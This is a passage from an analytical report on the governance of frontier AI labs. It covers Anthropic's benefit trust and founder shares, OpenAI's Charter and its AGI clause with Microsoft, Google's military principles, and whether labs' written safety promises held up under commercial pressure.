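Other founders with the same plans would very likely have chosen some kind of for-profit company, so the PBC form is weak evidence that the choice Anthropic's founders made mattered. The trust is much stronger evidence, because no other leading lab has one and the need for capital doesn't explain why a company would give up the right to choose its directors. The founders wanted the board to answer to somebody other than shareholders at what Anthropic calls "key junctures", when the board's decisions would affect people far beyond the company.

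Anthropic announced the trust in September 2023, two months before OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, so its designers had seen how OpenAI's structure worked but had not yet seen it fail.

### How the trust works

The trust's power comes from a single share. Anthropic created Class T stock when it closed its third large funding round in 2023, and the trust holds all of it. A change to the charter in September 2026 turned the trust's 1,000 shares into one. According to Lichtenberg, the share never expires.

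Morley and colleagues explain that the trustees could at first elect one of the five directors, then two, then three, as time passed or as the company reached fundraising targets. Anthropic said the trust would be able to elect a majority within four years, regardless of how much the company raised. Investors usually gain board seats as they put more money into a start-up. At Anthropic, their money could give the trustees control of the board sooner.

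There are five trustee seats. Trustees have no financial stake, but Weinberg and Pau (2026), in *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*, put their pay at hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. They serve one-year terms, which their fellow trustees can renew indefinitely. Zinner reports that the trustees choose new members by majority vote, after giving notice to the board's nominating and governance committee. Anthropic describes this as choosing them "in consultation with the company". Neither description includes a company veto, but the company has a chance to object before anyone joins.

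The trustees also have a right to advance notice of certain decisions. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), by the pseudonymous writer loops, gives two examples from the charter: transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else and transferring a majority of the shares. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, says that the trust can block major decisions. That seems too strong because, as Popular AI points out, Anthropic's filing denies the trustees any authority over strategy or daily management. They can learn of a decision early and press or replace the directors they elected, but they cannot block it.

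If the trustees became careless about safety, most of the people entitled to enforce the trust agreement in court would profit from models coming out sooner.

It is harder to say who can override the trust. In the September 2026 charter, loops found nothing that lets other shareholders do so. Turning the trust's share into ordinary stock requires the trust's consent as well as large majorities of several classes of shareholders. But the trust agreement contains the failsafe that Morley and colleagues described, which lets a large enough majority of shareholders override the trust. This makes some sense, because trustees who choose their own successors could otherwise entrench a mistake permanently. The Financial Times has put the required majority at 85% of shareholders. If every share counted equally, anyone with more than 15% could block an override, and Amazon alone came close to that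 after the listing.

An 85% vote of all shareholders would need the big investors' agreement, while the vote of founders and employees that Mowshowitz finds in the 2026 filing would not need any investor's agreement. For three years outsiders could not tell which vote applied, because Anthropic kept the trust agreement private. Bilanz was still describing its rules as undisclosed on 22 October 2026. Four days later Anthropic published the agreement with its stock market filing, as one of 33 exhibits that Rijo lists.

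### A majority for 38 days

The first five trustees included two AI risk specialists: Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND, and Paul Christiano, who now sits on the board of OpenAI's Foundation. Both had left by the spring of 2024. The trust elected its first director, the software executive Jay Kreps, in May 2024 and its second, the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, a year later.

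On 14 April 2026 Anthropic announced that the trust had appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and that directors appointed by the trust now made up a majority of the board. Outsiders had to infer which directors those were, because the announcement of Chris Liddell's appointment in February had not mentioned the trust. loops concludes by elimination that the trust chose Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors, while the business ethics professor Ewan Kingston thinks it more likely that Anthropic was counting Daniela Amodei. Since Anthropic's main safeguard is the way it appoints directors, it should be easy to find out who appointed each one.

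Kreps resigned on 22 May, so the majority lasted 38 days. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest, so he had the deciding vote on a board the trust was supposed to control. The seat was still empty in late October, when Anthropic published its filing.

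The trust also had vacancies. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the former California Supreme Court justice Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left it in August to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. Only three trustees remained until the physicist Christopher Stubbs joined in October. Cuéllar may have been an excellent choice for the job, but the move weakens the claim that trustees have no financial interest in the company, because a trustee who owns no shares can still hope for an executive's salary.

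No investor is known to have delayed any of these appointments. The trustees had the power to fill the board seat but left it empty during the months when Anthropic was redesigning its governance for the stock market. This is a poor record for a body that works mainly by making appointments. An empty seat has much the same effect on a vote as a seat the trustees don't control, though the delays don't show that they would give way in a dispute.

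### What the investors got

Some of Anthropic's early money came from FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022. *Anthropic's S-1*, by the share-trading firm Augment, says that FTX's bankruptcy estate held about 8% of the company and sold it in 2024 for a reported $884 million. The sale did not change who chose Anthropic's directors.

Amazon and Google came next, and both also sold Anthropic computing power. Augment puts Amazon's total commitment at up to $33 billion, part of it payable only when Anthropic reaches milestones. Britain's competition authority concluded in November 2024 that Google's early investment did not give Google material influence over Anthropic. That finding is weak evidence of Google's influence today, because Google promised up to $40 billion more in April 2026. Rijo reports a clause that caps Amazon's stake at 12%, but the final prospectus lists the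 stake at 14.6%, so the cap must have exceptions or have changed.

Venture investors had stronger rights than the cloud companies did. Holders of voting preferred shares elected one director, Yasmin Razavi of the venture firm Spark Capital. According to loops, earlier versions of the charter required the approval of either this director or 61% of the board for matters listed in a secret agreement. The trust's majority would have been 60% with three directors out of five, or 57% with four out of seven, so its directors could not have approved these matters by themselves, while the investors' director could. The September 2026 charter dropped the rule.

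The stock market listing then removed the investors' seat. Anthropic filed a confidential draft on 1 June 2026, published its plans on 26 October and began trading on 19 November. Oreskovic (2026), in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, reports that the price was above the expected range and valued the company at $1.5 trillion.

| Seats on the board | Who filled them before the listing | Who fills them now |
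| --- | --- | --- |
| Four | The trust | The trust, though a board committee can send its choice for one seat to an employee vote |
| Two | Common shareholders | The founders, through their special share |
| One | Preferred shareholders, mainly venture investors | The founders, through their special share |

The public sale raised $93.5 billion, including the extra shares the banks had an option to buy, according to Anthropic (2026). This was on top of the private sale of non-voting shares to technology companies. Anthropic's investors therefore put in more money than ever before and got fewer rights over the board. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* had suggested that the company's public benefit status could lead some investors to discount the shares. Nobody can know what the price would have been without that status, but any discount was small enough for Anthropic to sell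 above its price range.

The listing also weakened some of the suppliers' hold on Anthropic. Google's financing agreement still offered $20 billion, subject to conditions, and the $10 billion of shares Google bought in the private sale counted towards that total. AMD bought $2.5 billion of shares, which counted towards a $5 billion commitment that depended on the delivery and use of its chips. Zinner calculates that Anthropic turned $12.5 billion of conditional money into cash. This is what Pfeffer and Salancik would expect of an organisation trying to escape dependence on a few suppliers, although Anthropic still has to buy its chips and computing power from much the same companies.

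### The founders' special share

In August 2026 Weinberg and Pau reported that Anthropic planned to give its founders extra votes for the first time. Fundraising had reduced their combined stake to a small minority, and Dario Amodei owned about 2%. The resulting founders' special share, Class F, keeps 50.1% of the general vote no matter how many shares Anthropic issues later.

If most of the founders can't agree, their share votes in the same proportions as the public's. The share disappears once their jointly owned company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. Until then, according to the filing, buyers of ordinary shares generally cannot affect the outcome of any vote "regardless of how they vote".

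Lichtenberg reports that each founder holds about 240 million ordinary shares. Together the seven own between 9% and 10% of the company, and each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake, which would leave them with about 2%. Bebchuk and Roe's argument about controlling shareholders applies very strongly to such a small stake. In their example, giving up control raises the value of a company from 100 to 112. A founder group with 10% of the shares would gain 1.2 from this, but a group with 2% would gain only 0.24, so it would keep control even if control were worth only slightly more than that to it. The founders' stake is a strong reproduction mechanism as long as three of them stay.

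*Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report published by KSL, quotes the filing's justification that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". They may well be, but they also run the company, so the share does not check their power. Its introduction makes the trust the only body that could.

The trust's majority on the board is less secure than its four seats suggest. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch article, explains that the trustees have limited power over one of the four directors. When the trustees choose this director, or remove them without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can withhold approval and put the decision to a vote of Anthropic's employees. The trust can therefore freely choose only three of the seven directors, and needs the agreement of either the committee or the staff for its majority.

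Stock exchange rules would normally require independent directors on that committee, but they exempt companies in which one holder controls the election of directors. KSL reports that Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power over the board, and has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, a founder, on the committee that can challenge the trust's choices.

Employees vote through Class E stock, which has no economic value and which the founders cannot hold. Rijo notes that anyone who leaves for a competitor loses it. Anthropic's staff therefore have a formal say over the seat that decides who has a majority, which OpenAI's staff lacked in 2023. Whether this helps or harms the trust depends on what the staff want. Many of them joined because they worry about AI, and might support trustees who warned of a danger. But they also own shares, and most of OpenAI's employees sided with their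 chief executive when their shares were at risk.

### Whether control has followed money

Amazon and Google together own 28% of Anthropic but cannot elect any directors. The venture investors had a board seat and lost it. The strict claim that control follows money is wrong about Anthropic's board because of terms the founders set while they still had the power to do so. Labs with similar costs have also ended up with different arrangements. Google controls DeepMind completely, while OpenAI's directors answer to a foundation run by nearly the same people. The members of Anthropic's trust do not sit on the company's board, which is an advantage over OpenAI's design.

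Supporters of the structural explanation can reasonably reply that investors might well have picked the same directors as the trust. Of the four it has apparently chosen, Kreps, Hastings and Narasimhan have all led large companies, and Liddell was finance chief at two. Investors have little reason to fight for votes if they approve of how the trustees use theirs, so the trust could survive for years without ever restraining anyone. Mowshowitz makes a similar complaint from the opposite direction, calling the trust a good-governance body and not an AI safety body.

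Kingston argues that by the summer of 2026 the trustees knew a good deal about foreign policy and economic disruption but much less about the danger of losing control of AI systems. Stubbs is a physicist, so his arrival adds scientific judgement but does not fill that gap. Trustees who cannot evaluate a safety test themselves have to rely on the company's account of it.

The trust's defenders value general judgement and independence more. Anthropic quotes the trust's chair, Neil Buddy Shah, praising Ben Bernanke, the former head of the Federal Reserve who joined in the summer of 2026, for guiding the United States through a financial crisis "with expertise, independence, and sound judgment". These are reasonable qualities to look for, because a trustee with a secure reputation and no need of the job is free to defy a chief executive, while a technical expert who hopes to work in the industry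 may not be. Popular AI adds that the structure could protect long-term research from investors who want faster returns, though it also leaves authority over a widely used technology with a small group.

Other critics think the trust and the founders have too much power. Kahn reports the complaint that public shareholders will have little say over the company's direction. This is true, but shareholders knew it when they bought. The trust is also worth having because it limits their say, so this objection cannot count against the design in the same way as the complaint that the trustees are too weak.

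Neither side can point to a real conflict. Anthropic fell out with the Pentagon in 2026, and Axios thought its public benefit status arguably mattered in that dispute. But the Pentagon was a customer, not a supplier of capital, and the founders were the ones who resisted it. Anthropic has also revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its written safety commitments, without any public disagreement with the trustees. The trust's ability to persist under pressure therefore remains untested.

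A conflict might begin if the trustees considered a flagship model too dangerous to release. They could not stop the release themselves, so they would have to persuade the directors. If all four of the trust's directors voted to wait, they would outvote the founders' three. If one of the four disagreed, the trustees could replace that person, but if it was the director with the special status, the committee could send the matter to the staff. If Mowshowitz has read the filing correctly, the founders could also ask the employees to help them overrule the trust altogether. In either case, several thousand people who own shares in the company and work for the founders would decide.

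Once the founders' share lapses, KSL reports, the board will divide into three groups elected in different years, so nobody can replace all the directors at once. The trust's share has no end date. Unless somebody has used the override by then, the trustees will choose most of the board, with no founders to outvote them on other matters. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic only after enough founders have left. The design may therefore constrain the founders' successors more than it ever has the founders.

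## Did written promises survive pressure?

The leaders of all three labs also made written promises about what their companies would and would not do. A promise is much easier to make than a share structure, and usually much easier to change. The four main cases are OpenAI's pledge to stop competing with a safety-minded rival, the contract clause that kept OpenAI's most advanced technology from Microsoft, Google's limits on military work, and Anthropic's commitment to pause if its safety measures fell behind its models. By late 2026, only OpenAI's pledge to stop competing still had its original wording, and OpenAI had never had to act on it.

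### A pledge to help a rival

OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018, while it was still purely a nonprofit. Its leaders worried that labs close to building AGI would race each other and leave too little time for safety. They promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. They left the specifics to case-by-case agreements, but gave as a typical trigger a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

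The wording of OpenAI's Charter has not changed since at least March 2019, according to Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, but its legal force has. The capped-profit company's operating agreement, quoted in Not For Private Gain, put the company's duty to the Charter's principles ahead of "any obligation to generate a profit". OpenAI's December 2024 plan left the Charter out. In October 2025 the attorneys general brought it back by requiring the new company to publish it and, according to Delaware News (2025), to use its principles in carrying out the mission. A lawyer in the Delaware attorney general's office called this one of the key concessions. But according to Not For Private Gain, the pledge would legally bind the company only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, and it is not there.

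The attorneys general could probably go to court if OpenAI deleted the Charter. Enforcing its pledge to help a rival would be much harder, because every part of the condition is a matter of judgement. Somebody would have to decide whether the rival's values count as aligned and whether it is close enough to building AGI, and the rival has no right to sue. The obvious candidate is Anthropic, and the two companies have already struggled with a much smaller form of cooperation. Ehsan (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* that they got as far as contracts for testing each other's models before the deal collapsed.

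OpenAI has given little public sign of how it now regards the pledge. In April 2026, Altman (2026) set out five principles in *Our principles* without mentioning the pledge or the Charter. In the closest passage, he expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further, which a lab can do while still trying to win. His general reason for changing principles was that OpenAI had become a much larger force in the world and had to update its positions as it learned. He promised to be open about when and why they changed. In September, Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to confirm the commitment and describe any preparations for carrying it out.

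The Charter is also an example of what Thelen calls drift. In it, OpenAI still says that it publishes most of its research "today" and that it expects to publish less because of safety and security concerns. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size and training method. The technical report cited safety but also the competitive landscape, which the Charter had not given as a reason to publish less.

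### The clause that was meant to end at AGI

Willison records that Microsoft's 2019 deal covered only what OpenAI called "pre-AGI technologies". This limit let the nonprofit raise money without giving up the technology it existed to control.

| Date | Who decided that AGI had arrived | What that meant for Microsoft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | Not public | Its commercial rights covered only earlier technology |
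| 2023 | The nonprofit's board | AGI fell outside its licences and other commercial terms |
| October 2025 | OpenAI, subject to an independent expert panel | It would lose exclusivity, its share of OpenAI's revenue and its access to research methods, but keep models and products through 2032, including AGI |
| April 2026 | Nobody | No effect on its licence through 2032 or its revenue share through 2030 |

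The 2023 wording comes from OpenAI's explanation of its structure, quoted in Fanatical Futurist (2023). The companies also needed a definition precise enough for a contract, because lawyers could argue for years over whether a system outperforms humans "at most economically valuable work". Willison cites reports that, under an unpublished 2023 agreement, AGI would be achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This nearly reversed the clause's purpose, because the founders had wanted to keep AGI out of investors' hands, but the new test required systems that could earn enough to pay those investors in full.

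By late 2024 the clause was an obstacle to fundraising. Data Center Dynamics, summarising a Financial Times report, wrote that OpenAI was discussing removing it so that Microsoft could invest more. OpenAI wanted five-gigawatt data centres, which could cost at least $100 billion each. Altman said at a New York Times conference that the founders had not known how much capital they would need, and added, "If we knew those things, we would have picked a different structure." Microsoft also had reason to want a change, as it reportedly feared that OpenAI, which alone could decide when AGI had arrived, would declare it too early (Fortune, 2025).

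Under the terms that OpenAI (2025) announced with its reorganisation, Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models even after AGI and could now pursue AGI itself, with a limit on computing power if it used OpenAI's technology to do so before AGI was declared. OpenAI could develop some products with other companies and no longer had to offer Microsoft the first chance to supply its compute, though it promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. OpenAI also kept a financial interest in the definition of AGI, because it owed Microsoft a share of its revenue, roughly 20% according to Transformer, until the panel verified AGI. A verified declaration would therefore have saved OpenAI about $2 billion on every $10 billion of revenue.

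On 27 February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft stated that the definition of AGI and the process for recognising it were unchanged. On 27 April they announced new terms, under which OpenAI's payments to Microsoft run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Willison concluded that the AGI clause was dead. OpenAI (2026) said the change simplified the agreement and would give both companies flexibility and certainty. OpenAI also gained the right to sell all its products through any cloud provider, which it had good reason to want before a stock market listing.

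Either company could have taken the other to court over the clause, but they could also drop it if neither wanted to keep it. The nonprofit had a duty to keep it, but almost all its directors also sat on the board of the company that needed the money. The attorneys general could have made the clause a condition of the reorganisation but did not. Not For Private Gain called this a "poignant loss" but accepted that nonprofit control of AGI might be hard to combine with a stock market listing.

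The clause ended just before it might have mattered. Insider Monkey's *OpenAI Declares "AGI Era" With Astra Launch* reports that Brockman told a briefing on 3 September 2026 that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI. Under the 2023 wording, the same statement from the nonprofit's board would have taken the new model out of Microsoft's licence, at least if it also met the $100 billion test. If OpenAI officially adopted Brockman's view, that would also cancel the pledge in the Charter, because no other project could then reach AGI first.

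### Google and military work

Google's 2014 promise not to use DeepMind's technology for military purposes was as hard to enforce as the promise of a safety board, and neither side published the contract. The rest of Google had no comparable rule until its staff demanded one.

In 2017 Google joined Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Several thousand employees signed a letter opposing it in the spring of 2018, and about a dozen resigned. In June Google said it would not renew the contract, and Sundar Pichai published AI Principles that listed four kinds of application Google would not pursue. These were technology likely to cause overall harm, weapons and other technology whose main purpose is to injure people, surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms, and anything that is contrary to international law and human rights. Pichai added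 that Google would keep working with the military in other areas, such as cybersecurity and training.

At first, the principles seem to have cost Google business. In October 2018 it withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it could not be sure the work would fit its principles. It also said it lacked some of the required government certifications, so the principles may not have been the deciding reason. DeepMind and its three founders had gone further that summer by signing a public pledge not to help develop lethal autonomous weapons.

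Google's defence business then grew without any change to the text. In 2021 it and Amazon won a $1.2 billion cloud contract with the Israeli government, and in December 2022 Google became one of four suppliers sharing a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion. Google could argue that selling general computing services is not building weapons. About 200 DeepMind employees still asked the lab's leaders in a May 2024 letter to end its military ties, as Time magazine later reported. A month earlier, Google had dismissed about 50 people after protests against the Israeli contract. Staff pressure had led Google to write the rules in 2018, but by 2024 the company was much more willing to resist it.

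On 4 February 2025 Google removed the list of applications it would not pursue, including its specific bans on weapons and surveillance. It instead promised human oversight and due diligence in line with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, explained the change in a post that cited a global competition for leadership in AI in an increasingly complex geopolitical landscape. They argued that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments should work together on AI that supports national security. Hassabis had negotiated the 2014 condition and was one of the few people entitled to hold Google to it, but he now publicly supported a policy that contradicted it.

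Defence work followed quickly. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, and in December it made Google's Gemini the first model on an AI platform for its whole workforce. The Information reported in April 2026 that Google had agreed to let the Pentagon use its models in classified work for any lawful government purpose. Under the reported terms, the models were not intended for mass domestic surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but Google had no veto over lawful military decisions. These limits were therefore only a statement of intent, whereas the 2018 principles had left the decision with Google.

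### Anthropic's commitment to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy's AI Safety Levels are modeled on biosafety levels, the graded precautions that laboratories take with dangerous germs. Each level sets the protections Anthropic must have in place before it trains or releases a model with a given degree of danger. Anthropic promised to pause if its ability to build more capable models grew faster than its ability to protect them. The board had to approve any changes to the policy, and had to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust first.

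The company adjusted the policy several times before it gave up the pause. In October 2024 it lengthened the interval between rounds of safety testing from three months to six, to avoid rushed work. The policy had a real effect in May 2025, when the company put Claude Opus 4 under the stricter protections of the third level as a precaution, although it had not established that the model required them. However, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt pointed out that about a week earlier Anthropic had narrowed the same level's security standard to exclude theft by employees with access to systems handling the models. Even if that change was sensible, being able to edit a requirement just before meeting it gives a company a good deal of freedom.

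On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a third version, which dropped the promise to pause regardless of what competitors did. The company would now delay development if its leaders both considered it the leader of the AI race and thought the risk of catastrophe significant. Anthropic also separated the steps it would take by itself from those it recommended to the whole industry, and promised to publish a safety roadmap and regular reports on the risks of its models.

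Anthropic explained that its capability thresholds had proved ambiguous, that governments had acted slowly, and that no single company could meet some of the higher requirements alone. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told Time that it would not help anyone for Anthropic to stop training models while competitors were "blazing ahead". This is a serious argument, because if only the most careful lab stops, less careful ones will lead the field. But it applied equally in 2023, when it was already clear that rivals might not pause. The financial cost of stopping, however, had grown considerably. Twelve days before the revision, Anthropic had raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion, which a lab that paused would have struggled to justify. Nobody has shown that investors asked for the revision, but the need to justify that valuation may have influenced Anthropic without any such request.

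No outsider could have prevented it. The policy was not a contract, and the trustees had only a right to be consulted, although they could have replaced directors they had elected. California had begun to penalise large developers that break their own published safety frameworks, but Anthropic had written a separate document to comply with that law, so the Responsible Scaling Policy remained voluntary.

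### Does it help if an outsider can object?

| Promise | Who could enforce it | Pressure it met | State in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's Charter, published and used as principles | The two attorneys general | OpenAI's reorganisation | Kept, with weaker legal force |
| The pledge to stop competing and assist | Perhaps the attorneys general, but no rival | None yet | Still published, never tested |
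| The AGI clause | OpenAI and Microsoft | The need for capital | Reworded, then dropped in April 2026 |
| Military condition of DeepMind's sale | The founders, as Google employees | Google's defence business | Abandoned in practice |
| Google's list of banned applications | Nobody, though staff could protest | Competition and defence contracts | Dropped in February 2025 |
| Anthropic's commitment to pause | Its own board | Competition | Made conditional in February 2026 |

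The table broadly supports the idea that promises last where an outsider can enforce them, since the Charter is the only one backed by public officials and the only one still intact. But the Charter was also easy to keep, because posting a page on a website takes little effort and the company has never had to act on the demanding part of the document. The same evidence fits equally well with the hypothesis that companies keep promises until doing so becomes burdensome.

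Separating the two requires a promise that was costly and that an outsider could enforce. The AGI clause comes close, and it failed. Microsoft could enforce the contract, but it was also the company that the clause restricted. The nonprofit's right to appoint OpenAI's directors also became costly to investors, but it survived because officials who wanted to keep it could block the change. The hypothesis should therefore be narrowed to say that a promise is likely to last if somebody outside the company wants it kept and the company cannot change it without that person's consent.

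Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the best counterexample. In late February 2026, two days after it gave up the unconditional pause, Anthropic refused to allow the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon threatened to label the company a supply-chain risk, and then did. No outsider could have forced Anthropic to keep those limits. Its founders kept them because they wanted to and could afford to, since the contract was worth up to $200 million and the company had just raised $30 billion. Conviction can therefore protect a promise while the people who hold it are in charge. But the promise still depends on its original cause, which gives no assurance about their successors, or even about the founders themselves, who had changed their minds about pausing.

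The timing of the changes favours the structural explanation. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all gave up their commitments between February 2025 and April 2026, although Google is a subsidiary, Anthropic has a trust and OpenAI answers to a foundation. Who appoints the board made little visible difference to whether a voluntary promise survived competition. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six ways of governing AI, from rules on sentencing software to nuclear-style inspection, and describes the labs' voluntary commitments as having the weakest institutional design. That is one analyst's judgement, but the history of these promises is consistent with it.

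Enforcement also affects what companies are willing to promise. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its own policy for deciding when a model is safe, calls for stopping further development once a model reaches a critical level of danger. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with Californian and European rules. Not For Private Gain found that this document omits the commitment to stop, largely leaves out models used only inside the company, and reduces outside testing to something OpenAI "may" seek. Penalties under California's law apply to this narrower document. Companies have a reason to promise less when they can be penalized for breaking their promises, so a legally binding promise may last longer but offer less protection.

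Both OpenAI and Anthropic now prefer commitments that bind their competitors too. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman proposed that all frontier labs agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people, with proof of adequate safeguards before each step up. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they argued cautious labs would fall behind without shared rules, and said that OpenAI's own pause in September had come "at a real competitive cost". In 2018 OpenAI had promised to give way to a rival without asking for anything in return. The new proposal would bind everyone, but Altman and Brockman did not set the first limit, name anyone to check compliance, or propose a penalty for labs that do not comply.

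## What became of labs that started on other terms?

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI gave up important voluntary commitments within about fourteen months of one another. These three cases aren't enough to tell whether money or shared history was the reason, because the companies hire from the same pool of people, buy from the same suppliers, and have all survived. A fairer test needs labs selected by how they began, including some that fell behind or never tried to lead. The table adds eleven such cases, five of which began outside business, as charities, volunteer groups or public projects.

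| Lab | Founding form | Source of compute | Who controls it | Near the frontier? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Nonprofit, 2015 | Rented, mainly from cloud companies | The OpenAI Foundation appoints the board | Yes |
| Anthropic | PBC, 2021 | Rented, mainly from cloud companies | A trust elects most directors; founders hold most other votes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Ordinary company, 2010, sold in 2014 | Google | Google | Yes |
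| xAI | Nevada benefit corporation, 2023 | Its own data centres | Elon Musk, through SpaceX | Close, but slipping |
| Meta's lab | Division of a listed company, 2013 | Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, with about 60% of Meta's votes | Close |
| Mistral | Ordinary French company, 2023 | Rented, with its own data centre planned in 2025 | Founders and investors | Behind |
| Safe Superintelligence | Ordinary company, 2024 | Google's chips | Ilya Sutskever and investors | Hard to judge, because it planned no early products |
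| Thinking Machines | PBC, 2025 | Rented | Mira Murati, through extra votes | Not at first; it began by helping customers adapt other firms' models |
| DeepSeek | Company funded by its owner's hedge fund, 2023 | Chips the hedge fund bought | Liang Wenfeng | Fairly close |
| Allen Institute for AI | Nonprofit, 2014 | Gifts and grants, some from Nvidia | Its own board | No |
| EleutherAI | Volunteer group, 2020; nonprofit from 2023 | Donated | Its own board | No |
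| BigScience | Temporary research project, 2021 | A French public supercomputer | Nobody, because it ended in 2022 | Briefly, in size |
| Apertus | Project of Swiss public universities | A Swiss public supercomputer | The universities and the national computing centre | No |
| LawZero | Nonprofit, 2025 | Bought with gifts | Its own board | No, by design |

### Labs that began as companies

Elon Musk incorporated xAI in Nevada in March 2023 and a month later made it a benefit corporation, Nevada's version of the PBC, with the purpose of creating "a material positive impact on society and the environment". These details come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card on AI companies by a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. In May 2024 xAI dropped the status. MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* notes that Musk was then in a legal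 fight with OpenAI. xAI itself went to court against OpenAI that November, and it still called itself a Nevada benefit corporation in court papers the following May. Few people noticed the change, and *OpenAI Reorganizes For Profit*, an account of OpenAI's October 2025 deal, still listed xAI as a PBC.

xAI was a public benefit corporation (PBC) for thirteen months, and nobody outside the company had to agree to end that status. Unlike OpenAI's nonprofit, xAI had no attorney general overseeing its purpose. The people best placed to defend that purpose were shareholders, and Musk was the largest. xAI announced a $6 billion funding round in the month it dropped the status, so its investors may have preferred an ordinary company. They can't have needed one, since Anthropic and OpenAI have raised far more as PBCs.

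xAI then merged with Musk's social network X, and SpaceX, his rocket company, bought the combined business on 2 February 2026 in a share deal that valued it at about $250 billion. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) reported that the business had billions of dollars of debt and little revenue, much of which came from Musk's other companies. According to The D&O Diary (2026), two new Nevada companies had been set up for the deal less than two weeks earlier, with Musk as majority shareholder of both, in a state whose law is comparatively kind to managers.

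Musk holds 85.1% of SpaceX's votes, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). Only holders of its Class B shares can remove him as chief executive, chairman or director, and Fortune (2026) notes that he controls those shares, so he cannot be removed without his consent. xAI has changed its legal form several times, and Chu's *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive* (2026) reports that it was renamed SpaceXSI in October, but Musk has been in charge throughout. In Stinchcombe's terms, the original cause is still present, so nobody can tell whether any of xAI's arrangements would outlast it.

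Meta's lab has never had a separate legal identity. Facebook opened it in 2013 as a research division, and Zuckerberg's special shares give him the final word on it. For years Meta let anyone download its Llama models. Researchers and start-ups around the world came to rely on that policy, but Zuckerberg had the power to change it. By July 2026 Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, counted Meta among the companies with closed models.

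Mistral is the closest European equivalent. Three researchers from DeepMind and Meta founded it in Paris in 2023 as an ordinary start-up. In September 2025 it raised €1.7 billion. The Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML put in €1.3 billion of that for about 11% of the company, which made it the largest shareholder but did not give it control. The round equalled about a fifth of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

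Sutskever, who co-founded Safe Superintelligence, had voted to dismiss Altman in OpenAI's 2023 crisis. Murati, who founded Thinking Machines, was then OpenAI's technology chief and briefly took Altman's place. Safe Superintelligence is an ordinary for-profit, but Sutskever promised that it would sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence, so that its work would be "insulated from short-term commercial pressures". Investors, including Alphabet and Nvidia, still put in about $3 billion in its first year. Murati made Thinking Machines a PBC and raised $2 billion in 2025. According to press reports that year, her vote on the board would outweigh those of all the other directors combined.

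Both founders raised large sums while keeping control, before either had a significant product. Both had learned at OpenAI how quickly control can change hands, and Murati's extra vote would have prevented what happened there. But the sums were small by the standards of the leading labs, and the terms investors offer on $2 billion are weak evidence of the terms they would want on $100 billion.

DeepSeek began without outside investors. Liang Wenfeng founded it in 2023 with money from High-Flyer, his hedge fund, which had bought about 10,000 Nvidia chips before the United States restricted their export to China. The lab's funder therefore also controlled it, as at Google, but a hedge fund has no search engine or cloud business that depends on the lab's models. DeepSeek used this freedom to publish its models for anyone to run. Liang also had room to make commitments about oversight, but he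 made few. The Future of Life Institute found no published safety framework and no whistleblower policy.

### Labs that began outside business

EleutherAI came closest to being a volunteer-run frontier lab. In 2020 a group of programmers who had met online set out to copy GPT-3, the OpenAI model that outsiders could use only through a paid service. They trained their first large models on chips that Google lent free to researchers. In February 2022 they released a larger model, trained on computers lent by the cloud company CoreWeave. It had 20 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training), compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. EleutherAI became a nonprofit in 2023 and turned to interpretability (the study of what happens inside models), datasets and testing tools. One of its founders, Connor Leahy, had already left to start a company.

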